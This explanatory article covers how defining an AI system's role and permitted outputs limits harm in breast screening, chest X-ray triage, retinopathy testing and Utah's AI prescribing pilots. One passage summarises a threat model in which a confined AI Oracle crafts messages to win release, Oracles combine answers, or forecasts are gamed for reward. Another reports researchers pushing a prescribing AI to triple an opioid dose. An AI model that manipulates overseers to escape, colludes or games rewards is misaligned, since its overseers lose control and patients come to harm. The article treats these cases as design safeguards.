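# Limiting harm from AI systems by defining their task and outputs

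## What does it mean to define an AI system's task and outputs?

Defining an AI system's task and outputs means deciding, before anyone uses the system, which cases it handles, which answers it can give and what people may do with those answers. Developers, hospitals and regulators write such definitions to limit harm. A definition limits the effects of the underlying model's mistakes but does not make the model more accurate.

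A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. One used for breast screening processes the X-ray images, or mammograms, from a woman's visit and returns a number between 0 and 1, higher where the images look more like cancer. The clinic sets a threshold, and any score above it counts as positive. The clinic also decides how to use the scores. It could move high-scoring exams to the front of the radiologist's queue, or ask another radiologist to look at them. It could also tell women with low scores that they are clear, without any radiologist looking at their images. If the score only orders the queue, a woman with cancer who gets a low score waits somewhat longer for a radiologist. But if a low score closes the case, nobody looks for her tumour until she has symptoms or returns for her next screening, which in Britain is normally three years later.

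*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 workflows for one commercial classifier, Mia, in Aberdeen, and finds that Mia added reading work in one role but would remove over a third of it in others. All 10,889 women in the study got the usual British double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Where Mia recommended recalling a woman for more tests and the human readers had not, a panel of senior readers looked again. The panel found 11 cancers on top of the 106 that routine reading had found, but recalls rose by 11.3% and reading work by 6%. The team then simulated other uses. When Mia replaced the second reader in every case where it agreed with the first, reading work fell by 44% and recalls by 5.8%, but the workflow missed one cancer that double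 reading had caught. When Mia used a lower threshold and replaced the second reader only where it and the first reader both saw no reason for recall, work fell by 37% and recalls by 12.2%, and the workflow missed none of the cancers that double reading had caught. The simulations assume that people would read just as they did before, and a difference of one cancer at one site is weak evidence for preferring either workflow.

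Medical researchers studying tests made the general point long before. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, a framework for designing trials, argues that better accuracy does not help patients unless it changes diagnoses and treatment. Similarly, an error harms someone only through an action or omission that affects them.

### Five choices

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate, treats otherwise identical products as different devices if their makers intend them for different contexts of use. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists what a statement of intended use should cover, including the patients, the users, the software's inputs and outputs, and where these fit in the clinical workflow. To limit harm, a definition makes five choices: which cases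 the system receives, which outputs it can produce, who receives them, what the recipient may do, and what happens to a case when the system produces no output.

The Aberdeen study is an example of the first choice. Mia received only exams that had exactly one of each of the four standard views and came from patients whose image files recorded them as female. Mia did not read 1,260 exams, about one in ten, because they fell outside its criteria. De Vries and colleagues point out that the reported gains do not extend to those women, so the average gain across everyone who attends screening is smaller.

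A system's output set is the complete list of outputs it can give. Mia computes a continuous score, but the panel saw only a recommendation to recall and up to three outlined regions of the breast. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) evaluated software with a smaller output set. The software looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans and shows the radiologist a single yes-or-no flag for each exam.

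That radiologist could see the flag while interpreting the scan. In Aberdeen, the ordinary readers never saw Mia's opinion; only the senior panel did, after the routine decision. So who receives the output also determines whether the human reading is independent of the machine's.

What the person receiving an AI's output has the power to do with it matters as much as that person's skill. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, found that researchers most often let the AI replace one of two radiologists while a specialist settled any disagreement. In another arrangement, with only one radiologist and no specialist, the woman is called back if either the AI or the radiologist flags the exam as abnormal, so nobody can overrule a false alarm from the AI.

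The fifth choice, the default path, is easy to forget because it matters only when something goes wrong or the system produces no output. It is not a separate item on IMDRF's list of seven elements. It mattered a great deal in Aberdeen, where an old coding error ended computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity and kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, from reaching Mia. Those women got the same double reading as everyone else, and readers found cancer among them at almost the same rate (10.2 per 1,000, against 10.3 in the rest). If the clinic had treated the absence of a flag as a clean result, the error would have left nearly 5,000 mammograms unread.

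### Four roles

A system's role is what its output does in the workflow. The harm from a given mistake depends heavily on which of four roles the system has.

*Triage* changes the order in which people review cases, but every case still gets its usual review. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) describes triage devices as software that identifies exams with urgent findings and moves them up the reading queue. The direct harm is delay, which can affect patients whom the software was never meant to assess. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) calls these devices "double-edged swords" because they speed up the diagnosis of one condition by making patients with other conditions wait.

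*Referral* sends a case to a person or service for further assessment. In live use in Aberdeen, Mia referred 1,345 exams to the senior panel, which recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Most of the referrals led to no cancer diagnosis, but the panel spent half a minute or less on 63% of the exams it was sent. A missed referral did no new harm there, because two people had already read the exam. But if patients can reach a specialist only through the AI's referral, a failure to refer has much the same effect as clearing the case.

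*Rule-out* clears a case as negative so that no person reviews it. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) describes a queue from which the AI removes the negative cases before the radiologist starts. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certificate for this use in breast screening. The certificate covers only organised population screening, and at least one radiologist must still read every exam that the AI does not classify as clearly normal, according to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026). Vara calls the product "Autonomous Triage", which is misleading because triage leaves every case with a reader. Eleven months earlier, the company's breast AI had gained a certificate as an independent second reader or as decision support (Vara, 2025), so one product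 line was certified for several roles in under a year.

A *final decision* takes effect on a person without further human judgement. Rule-out is a one-sided case, because the system can close a case but cannot order anything. Utah is testing a fuller version with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI only proposes prescriptions in the first stage and makes final decisions from the 101st patient onward, although the model and the list of drugs it can choose from stay the same.

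A system in any of these roles may also decline to answer. Abstention means giving no answer on a case, regardless of who handles it next. Mia, for example, abstained on the 1,260 exams outside its criteria. Deferral means passing the case to a particular recipient, taking into account how well that recipient is likely to do. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a pathway in which the AI handles exams with very low or very high scores and passes the rest to a radiologist. A middling score shows only that the model is unsure. Passing these exams on makes sense as deferral if radiologists do better on them than the model does.

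### Counting errors

For a yes-or-no question every case ends up in one of four groups. A true positive (TP) has the condition and gets a positive result, and a false negative (FN) has it and gets a negative one. A true negative (TN) is a healthy case with a negative result, and a false positive (FP) is a healthy case with a positive one. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the system catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it correctly passes:

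$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

*Prevalence* is the share of all cases that have the condition, $(TP+FN)/(TP+FN+TN+FP)$. The person who receives a result usually wants to know something else: given this result, how likely is the disease? The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are right, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are right:

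$$\text{PPV} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{TN}{TN+FN}$$

Writing $s$ for sensitivity, $c$ for specificity and $p$ for prevalence gives

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{sp}{sp+(1-c)(1-p)}, \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{c(1-p)}{c(1-p)+(1-s)p}$$

so both predictive values change with the population even if the system's sensitivity and specificity hold steady. Imagine a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10,000 women of whom 1% have cancer, roughly the rate in Aberdeen. It catches 90 of the 100 cancers and raises 990 false alarms, which makes the PPV about 8%. The NPV is 99.9%. In a clinic for women with symptoms, where let us say 20% have cancer, the PPV rises to 69% and the NPV drops to 97%.

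High accuracy and a high NPV can mean very little when a disease is rare. A program that called all 10,000 women in the screening example healthy would be right 99% of the time and have an NPV of 99%, but its sensitivity would be zero.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds. Two systems with the same curve could still suit different roles. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, modelled an AI that screens cases before a radiologist does. They proved, for several standard models of how the two sets of scores are related, that rule-out works better when the AI and radiologist agree more on diseased cases and less on healthy ones. This is because, in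 rule-out, a patient is recalled only if both flag the case, so both must catch a cancer for it to be found and both must make the same false alarm for it to lead to a recall. If a positive result from the AI is instead enough for a recall, the opposite holds, and an AI that catches the cancers radiologists miss is more useful.

### Assurance claims

An assurance claim is a statement about a system's safety or performance that needs evidence before anyone uses the system in a given role. Engineers in safety-critical industries assemble such claims into an assurance case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes the standard definition of an assurance case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". The definition of the task is part of the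 claim, because without a role and context there would be nothing definite to test. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives the example of a control system that is "acceptably safe to operate" within a stated role and context.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how engineers build a safety argument by splitting a top claim into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. For rule-out in breast screening, the top claim might be that a clinic can safely leave low-scoring exams unread. The smaller claims would cover how many cancers the AI misses at the chosen threshold, whether the clinic's X-ray machines produce images like those in the tests, and what happens if performance slips. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) separates the claim that the model meets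 its safety requirements from the claim that those requirements properly reflect what the wider system needs in order to be safe. The second claim can be false even if the model passes every test, because the tests may have been written for a different job.

Vara's certificate raises this issue. The company's best-known study followed more than 460,000 women and, as MedTech Dive reported, compared ordinary double reading with AI-supported double reading, which found more cancers. That is strong evidence for a claim about AI-supported reading, but only indirect evidence about exams that no radiologist reads. Constantin noted that the study tested a different mode from the newly certified one.

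### Stated limits and enforced limits

Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard, and they rank the ways of dealing with one. For medical devices, rapath's *Risk management* says the maker should first design the hazard away, then add protective measures such as interlocks and alarms, and only then turn to information. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, on the international risk standard for devices, counts warnings, instructions and user training as information. Information comes last but is still a legitimate measure, according to Johner Institute's *risk minimization*. The ranking makes sense because a warning works only if the user reads it, remembers it and has time to act on it. Designing the hazard away doesn't depend on the user in this way, since software that has no function for closing a case cannot close one by mistake.

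By this ranking, a definition that exists only in a manual is information, the weakest kind of control. A definition limits harm to the extent that something enforces it, and the instruction "For use in screening only" does not stop anyone from loading another kind of image.

Software can do some of the enforcement. The Aberdeen entry rule worked this way, since exams without the standard views never went to Mia. Vara describes a monitor that tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when these figures fall outside set limits. This enforces a default path, although the company's announcement gives no numbers for the limits. With rule-out in particular, such a monitor will detect some failures late, because a cancer in an exam that nobody read may go unnoticed until the woman develops symptoms or has her next screening.

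Law can also enforce a definition. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes the state's rules only for the services in the company's written proposal and forbids the company to use that relief for anything else. This gives the company a strong reason to stay within its task but, unlike a fixed list of drugs inside the program, does not block the software from issuing a prescription outside its task.

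Enforcement covers only the conditions that are checked. The Aberdeen filter checked the number of views and the recorded sex. A mammogram from a woman who had come in with a lump would have passed both checks, and only the clinic's own procedures would have kept it out.

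## What must be shown when the same model triages, refers, rules out or decides?

The evidence a developer must provide for a model depends on what happens to the people it misclassifies, and that depends on the model's role. In 10,000 cases, of which 1% have the disease, the classifier from the earlier screening example, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, gives 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 990 false positives and 8,910 true negatives. Products of roughly this quality are on the market. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* gives a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 89.9% for a device that detects blood clots in the lungs.

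Not all of the 10 missed and 990 wrongly flagged people come to harm, and some would have fared no better without the classifier, because human readers also make mistakes. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which raters identified missed findings in 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports and 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports. Human reading is clearly an imperfect baseline, although these percentages aren't miss rates among sick patients. For the worked example, we assume that a human reader working alone misses 15 of the 100 sick people and raises 990 false alarms.

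### Triage

With triage, a person still reads all 10,000 cases. If the flags don't change how the reader judges a case, the reader finds the same 85 sick people as before, and the classifier's errors only affect how long people wait.

A patient whom the classifier misses can still wait a long time. If 110 scans have built up overnight and each takes six minutes to read, a sick patient who is tenth in line waits 54 minutes while the nine scans ahead are read. Suppose the classifier misses this patient and flags 11 of the 100 scans further back, about the number expected when 10.8% of all cases are flagged. Those 11 move ahead of the patient, who now waits 120 minutes for 20 scans to be read. The extra hour can matter a great deal for a stroke, though it hardly matters for a screening mammogram.

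This patient is unlucky, and average delays are much smaller. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, modelled a radiologist who breaks off to read each flagged case as soon as it arrives. In the simplest version, scans arrive at random and take $t$ minutes to read on average. Let $\rho$ be the share of the radiologist's time that the whole list takes up, and $\rho_+$ the share that flagged scans take up. The average waits, counting interruptions, are then

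$$W_{\text{no AI}} = \frac{t\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad W_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{t\rho_+}{1-\rho_+}, \qquad W_{\text{unflagged}} = \frac{t}{1-\rho}\left(\rho + \frac{\rho_+}{1-\rho_+}\right)$$

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* treats $\rho = 0.8$ as a moderately busy clinic. If each scan takes six minutes in such a clinic, the average wait without the classifier is 24 minutes. With it, the 90 sick people it catches wait about half a minute, and the 10 it misses wait 27 minutes, so patients with the target disease benefit overall. The benefit shrinks in a quiet department because there are few patients to move ahead of. The blood-clot device, for instance, saved 22 minutes in working hours but made no clear difference at nights and weekends. A developer therefore cannot establish the benefit of triage from accuracy alone.

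The averages above also leave out patients with other urgent conditions. *A Quantitative Framework* simulated a queue of brain scans in which software checked for blocked arteries but no software checked for bleeding around the brain. When the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the blockage-free scans it checked, patients with bleeding waited up to 15 minutes longer on average. With more false alarms, the delay grew to about 50 minutes. Nobody has yet confirmed the multi-disease model with hospital data, but the mechanism is hardly in doubt, because moving one scan up the queue pushes others down.

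Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, measured the longest waits as well as the average. They simulated the chest X-ray list of a Hamburg hospital, with about a million X-rays. Sorting by urgency cut the average time to a report for a collapsed lung from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest time rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes. Lowering the threshold so that the software missed only 5% of cases raised the longest time further, to 1,293 minutes, probably because more false alarms went ahead of the cases the software still missed. A cap on waiting, after which any X-ray moved to the front, brought the longest time down to 979 minutes and added only three minutes to the average.

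Triage software may carry risk even if it only reorders a list. The US rule on such software, as FindLaw prints it, forbids it to remove cases from the queue. But in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused a petition that would have exempted triage software and three other types of radiology software from review before sale if certain conditions were met. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency rejected the claim that radiologists readily notice when such software gets worse, because the truth about a patient may come out only after a misdiagnosis. That argument applies more to diagnostic software than to triage software. The FDA also argued, in a point that applies directly to triage, that much of what a company learns in developing a triage or diagnostic product for one medical condition may not carry over to the next.

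Triage is safer than rule-out with the same model, provided that someone reads the whole list in time. The Hamburg simulation met this condition by design, because the virtual radiologist emptied the list once every 24 hours, but real lists may not empty. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. In the formulas, as $\rho$ approaches 1, the wait for unflagged cases grows without limit while flagged cases still move quickly. A classifier that keeps sending low-scoring cases to the bottom of such a list is close to ruling them out, although nobody has produced the evidence that rule-out requires.

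### Referral

Suppose the classifier works alongside the human reader and refers to a specialist any case that it flags but the reader passed as healthy. The reader missed 15 sick people. If the classifier's errors are independent of the reader's, it flags 13 or 14 of them, and a specialist who recognises the disease can then correct the reader's mistake. The 10 people the classifier misses are no worse off than with human reading alone.

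Of the 990 healthy people whom the classifier flags, the reader had already recalled about 99, which leaves about 891 needless referrals. The specialist therefore assesses about 67 people for each extra sick person found. The classifier's positive predictive value across all cases, one in 12, greatly overstates the yield here because the reader has already picked out most of the sick people. In Aberdeen, where two people had read every exam, the panel looked at 122 referrals for each extra cancer. So a developer must measure the yield of referral among the cases that usual care has passed, and show that the specialist has time to assess the referrals.

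If people can reach the specialist only through a referral from the classifier, the 10 sick people it misses get no assessment. A specialist who is as good as the human reader then finds about 76 of the 90 sick people referred, fewer than the 85 the reader would have found alone. The claim that referral only adds to safety holds only if people can also reach the specialist by the ordinary route.

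### Rule-out

With rule-out, the classifier closes 8,920 cases and the reader sees the other 1,080. Reading work falls by 89%, but no reader looks at the 10 sick people among the closed cases.

The reader would have missed some of these 10 anyway. The reader alone misses 15 sick people, and the classifier alone misses 10. If they make errors independently, the two together miss 23 or 24. The total is 15 if the reader would also have missed all 10, and 25 if the reader would have caught them all. Testing the classifier alone cannot show which of these totals is closest to the truth.

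Mastrianni and colleagues estimated how many cancer detections would be lost if an AI ruled out some mammograms before radiologists read them, using 119 cancerous and 271 non-cancerous images from Emory University. Radiologists alone caught 76.3% of the cancers. With the AI set to catch 85% and radiologists reading only the images it flagged, the two together caught an estimated 69.7%. They would have caught about 65% if their errors had been independent, but they missed some of the same cancers. The estimate assumes that radiologists would keep using the same thresholds, which the team considers unlikely.

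Rule-out also prevents false alarms. With independent errors, only 99 of the reader's 990 would remain. Sensitivity falls and specificity rises, and *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* points out that this makes an ambiguous comparison almost inevitable. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Call that number $w$. In the example, rule-out misses 8.5 more sick people on average and prevents 891 false alarms. Leaving aside the reading time it saves, it is better than the reader alone only if

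$$8.5\,w < 891, \quad \text{that is, } w < 105$$

A hospital that regards a missed cancer as worse than 105 false alarms should reject this design.

The number of sick people the classifier clears also depends on prevalence, which *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts at 1% to 20% for disease in chest X-rays. At 5% prevalence, the same classifier clears 50 sick people instead of the 10 it clears at 1%, but the negative predictive value falls only from 99.9% to 99.4%. The reader alone would have missed 75 of the 500 sick people, and if their errors were independent, the reader and classifier together would miss about 118. A developer who reports only the negative predictive value could move the product to a sicker population with almost no drop in reported performance.

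One remedy is to lower the threshold. Nash and colleagues report sensitivities above 99% for AI that clears chest X-rays, at specificities between 28% and 67%. At the earlier prevalence of 1%, a sensitivity of 99% would leave one sick person among the cleared cases. But the classifier would clear only about 2,800 to 6,600 cases instead of 8,920, which would remove much of the saving in work.

Proving such a high sensitivity takes a large study. Even if the classifier catches every case, the study needs about 300 sick people to give 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 99%. At 1% prevalence, that means around 30,000 exams, with enough follow-up to reveal any missed cases.

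Evidence becomes harder to collect once rule-out begins, because hospitals normally audit disagreements between readings, and a cleared case has no human reading to compare. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample. In the worked example, re-reading 5% of the cleared cases means 446 exams, with about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10 missed people. If the number of misses doubled, the chance would rise only to 64%, so a small audit could take a long time to reveal a serious decline. It is better to gather evidence while people still read every case. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that Vara's certificate draws on seven years of monitoring across every case. To the extent that radiologists read those cases, the company could check its "normal" results against theirs, which will be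 harder from now on.

A rule-out claim must also define what the system rules out. A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray for cancer may notice something else, which will be missed if the system has closed the image. Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. Clearing the image should also not close the case of a patient who may still need other tests. They give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

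### Final decision

Now suppose that a positive result leads straight to treatment and a negative one leads to no further action. The 10 missed people go untreated, and 990 healthy people get treatment they do not need, 11 for every sick person treated. The classifier misses fewer sick people than the human reader (10 against 15) and raises the same number of false alarms, but a human reader's false alarm normally leads to more tests. Carey reports the FDA's observation that a doctor often cannot tell a true positive from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy. A system that goes directly from the image to treatment skips the tests that separate the 90 sick people from the 990 healthy ones.

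A model that is accurate enough to order a queue may be far from accurate enough to decide on treatment. If 10,000 people are tested at 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, the classifier can wrongly flag only 10 of the 9,900 healthy people for nine in ten positive results to be right. That requires a specificity of about 99.9%. At 5% prevalence, the required specificity is about 99.5%.

Even excellent accuracy doesn't show that patients are better off, so the developer also needs to compare patient outcomes after the system's decisions with outcomes after human decisions. Utah's staged approach to AI prescribing collects some evidence before doctors reduce their oversight, but the first stage is small. If doctors found no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they found none among 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. The developer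 must also show that someone can discover a wrong decision and reverse it in time, which is easier with an acne cream than with surgery.

### What the claims rest on

A safety case, an assurance case for safety, has to stay true after launch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as a process that continues throughout a system's life, and traces its formal beginnings to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) gives the example of ACR Assess-AI, which monitors imaging AI at several healthcare facilities. When it detects falling performance or disagreement, administrators can review the imaging cases. This monitoring suits triage better than rule-out, because every triaged case eventually gets a human report, while cases cleared by rule-out get none.

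The role also determines how much of the safety argument rests on the model. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), which discusses assurance for healthcare AI, argues that the field is least equipped to support the claim that people can trust a system to behave as its role requires even where nothing constrains it. A hospital that uses the model for triage can largely avoid this claim, because safety depends mostly on whether staff read the list in time, which the hospital can measure. When the model makes the final decision, no human check follows, so the argument depends on the model, any limits built into its outputs and the means of reversing its mistakes.

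| Role | Main harm | Assurance claims | Evidence needed | Default-path assumption that, if false, undoes the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Delay for missed cases and for urgent conditions the software does not look for | Flagged cases get an earlier reading, and no case waits beyond a safe limit | Average and longest waits for each group of patients at the site's real workload | Staff read every unflagged case in time, even when there is a backlog |
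| Referral | Needless assessments, and missed disease if the system is the only way to a specialist | Referrals find disease that usual care misses, and the specialist can handle the numbers | Yield among cases that usual care passed; the specialist's accuracy and workload; follow-up of people without a referral | People without a referral still get their usual assessment |
| Rule-out | Disease in cleared cases that nobody reads | Extra misses, compared with people alone, stay within an agreed limit at this site's prevalence | Large studies with follow-up of cleared cases; overlap between human and AI misses; random re-reads | A case goes to a reader whenever the system fails or gives no answer |
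| Final decision | Wrong action on false positives and no action on false negatives | People fare at least as well as under human decisions, and staff can reverse errors in time | Outcomes compared with human decisions; local predictive values; tests of review and reversal | A person takes over when the system fails, abstains or faces a challenge |

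## What harm does a short list of permitted outputs prevent?

A short list of outputs prevents any harm that would need an output missing from the list. Software that can only answer "refer" or "do not refer" may be wrong about every patient, but it cannot prescribe a drug or cancel an operation. To put this formally, let $O$ be the output set, and let $H(x,o)$ be the direct harm on case $x$ when the system gives output $o$ and everyone acts on it as the workflow requires. Whatever output $o$ the model picks,

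$$H(x,o) \le \max_{o' \in O} H(x,o')$$

so the direct harm is never greater than that of the worst output on the list for that case. The bound does not depend on how the model chooses. It covers a badly trained model, and even one that an attacker controls, as long as separate software enforces the list.

The worst output differs from case to case. Doctors usually avoid giving retinoids, a common group of acne drugs, to pregnant women. If a list includes a retinoid, the bound on harm is higher for a pregnant patient than for most others. The developer can lower it by dropping the drug or by keeping pregnant patients out of the system. The bound covers only a single case, and small harms can add up over a million cases.

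A shorter list isn't always safer, because dropping an output may remove the right answer, even though it never raises the bound on harm. If a patient needs an antibiotic and the list contains only three creams with no antibiotic in them, every option is wrong. A good list therefore includes at least one output that does little harm in any case, usually a referral to a person.

A list of $k$ outputs also limits how much information the system can send. Each answer carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. This assumes that answers arrive at fixed times, because a delay can carry information too. By comparison, a 100-character message drawn from 26 letters and a space can carry up to 475 bits. The limit matters if the system might leak secrets or manipulate the people who read its answers. The number of bits doesn't measure potential physical harm, since a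 single bit is enough to start or withhold a treatment.

### Question-answering AIs with few answers

Researchers who worried about manipulation proposed answer lists for AIs far more capable than a mammogram classifier. They called an AI that can only answer questions an Oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that an Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and earns its highest possible reward if its answers lead people to release it from confinement. If it can write anything, and some message would get it released, it will write that message. Their "low-bandwidth Oracle" can only pick from a list that its designers have checked for dangerous answers. In the most extreme version, the list is just yes and no. For more general questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, though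 it is hard to see how anyone could make that estimate with confidence.

Answers that are safe one at a time may be dangerous together. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Together, the two Oracles can then send any ten-bit message, including ones the designers would never have allowed. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, so that neither Oracle gains by contributing to a dangerous combined message. They also require that an Oracle's reward depend only on its current answer. Drug lists have a similar problem, because two drugs that are safe alone may interact badly.

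A short list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a simulation in which forecasts affect company profits. Once a forecast is public, the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the public forecast is 6. If the forecast is 10.5, the company earns exactly that, since 4.2 plus 6.3 is 10.5. A program rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would therefore do best by announcing 10.5. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that freedom in phrasing an answer makes self-fulfilling predictions easier, so a fixed list should help somewhat. But it is safer to ask questions whose right answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it. Announcing an answer doesn't change whether a photograph shows eye disease, but it can often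 change whether a company does well or an official refuses an application.

### An eye test with three outputs

The FDA authorised the software IDx-DR in April 2018 to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph each eye twice, and the software returns a result without a doctor reading the images. The FDA's summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reprints, lists three possible outputs: more than mild retinopathy detected, more than mild retinopathy not detected, or insufficient image quality.

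The company tested the system at ten primary care sites on 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed eyes and got four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images of the same patients with a different camera, and three expert readers graded the disease by majority vote without knowing the software's result. The table covers the 857 people whose images the readers finished grading.

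| Output | What the clinic should do | People with the disease | People without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | Refer the patient to an eye specialist immediately | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | Strongly encourage the patient to test again later | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient quality | Retest immediately or refer | 10 | 28 |

Among the 819 people who got one of the two disease results, sensitivity was 87.4% (target 85%) and specificity was 89.5% (target 82.5%). The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.9%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The company had deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar, and about 24% of those analysed had the disease. The positive predictive value was 73%, but it would fall to about 48% in a clinic where 10% of people had the disease.

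A positive result from IDx-DR refers the patient to a specialist, so the worst it can cause is an unnecessary visit. After a negative result, no specialist looks at the photographs, which brings the system closer to ruling out disease. The main concern is therefore the 25 people it wrongly passed. IDx-DR caught everyone with disease at level 43 or above on the standard severity scale, where disease counted as more than mild from level 35. It missed one of the 29 people whose photographs showed clinically significant swelling near the centre of the retina. The FDA argued that retinopathy progresses slowly, that later tests give further chances to find it, and that people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway. The yearly visit is the weakest safeguard for the patients who have most to gain from the product, because they don't go to an eye specialist.

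Only 4% of patients received the insufficient-quality output, but it does more for safety than that share might suggest. About a quarter of these patients had the disease, roughly the same share as in the rest of the trial. If clinics treated a failed test as negative, the system would catch 173 of the 208 patients with the disease, or 83%, which is below the target. If clinics referred every patient whose test failed, 183 of the 208, or 88%, would reach a specialist. According to the instructions, clinics should retest or refer patients whose test fails, and those whose test fails even after eye drops have widened their pupils may have sight-threatening retinopathy.

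The wording of IDx-DR's negative result, "more than mild diabetic retinopathy not detected", is clumsy, but it can also prevent harm. IDx-DR does not test for glaucoma, and a patient who heard "your eyes are healthy" might skip the glaucoma check that the instructions separately recommend.

### Acne drugs and loosening review

Unlike IDx-DR, which cannot treat anyone, Nolla Health's AI in Utah can start a treatment, so its worst output is a wrong drug. It can only choose from a short list of acne treatments that patients put on their skin, so even a serious misjudgment cannot lead it to prescribe an opioid. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that patients with severe or complex acne go to a doctor instead.

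In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic offers an AI that renews existing prescriptions. Within weeks of its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, security researchers got the system to triple a patient's opioid dose and to produce false claims about vaccines. Software that could only output "renew at the current dose" or "send to a doctor" could not have done either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), on prescription renewals, counts the design of the drug list among four considerations that offset the risk of renewing drugs without a patient's full medical record.

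Even so, a skin cream can harm a patient it doesn't suit. Nolla's patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. If the list includes a retinoid, a pregnant patient's safety depends on the questionnaire, because a face scan cannot show pregnancy. A patient whose rash isn't acne might also use the cream for weeks before getting the right diagnosis.

The pilot limits these remaining harms with three stages of human review, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. In the second, a physician reviews cases at least weekly. In the last, a physician reviews 10% of each month's prescriptions, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a doctor. To move to the next stage, the company must reach 95% agreement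 with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so a pilot that began on 5 October 2026 cannot reach the last stage before 28 December.

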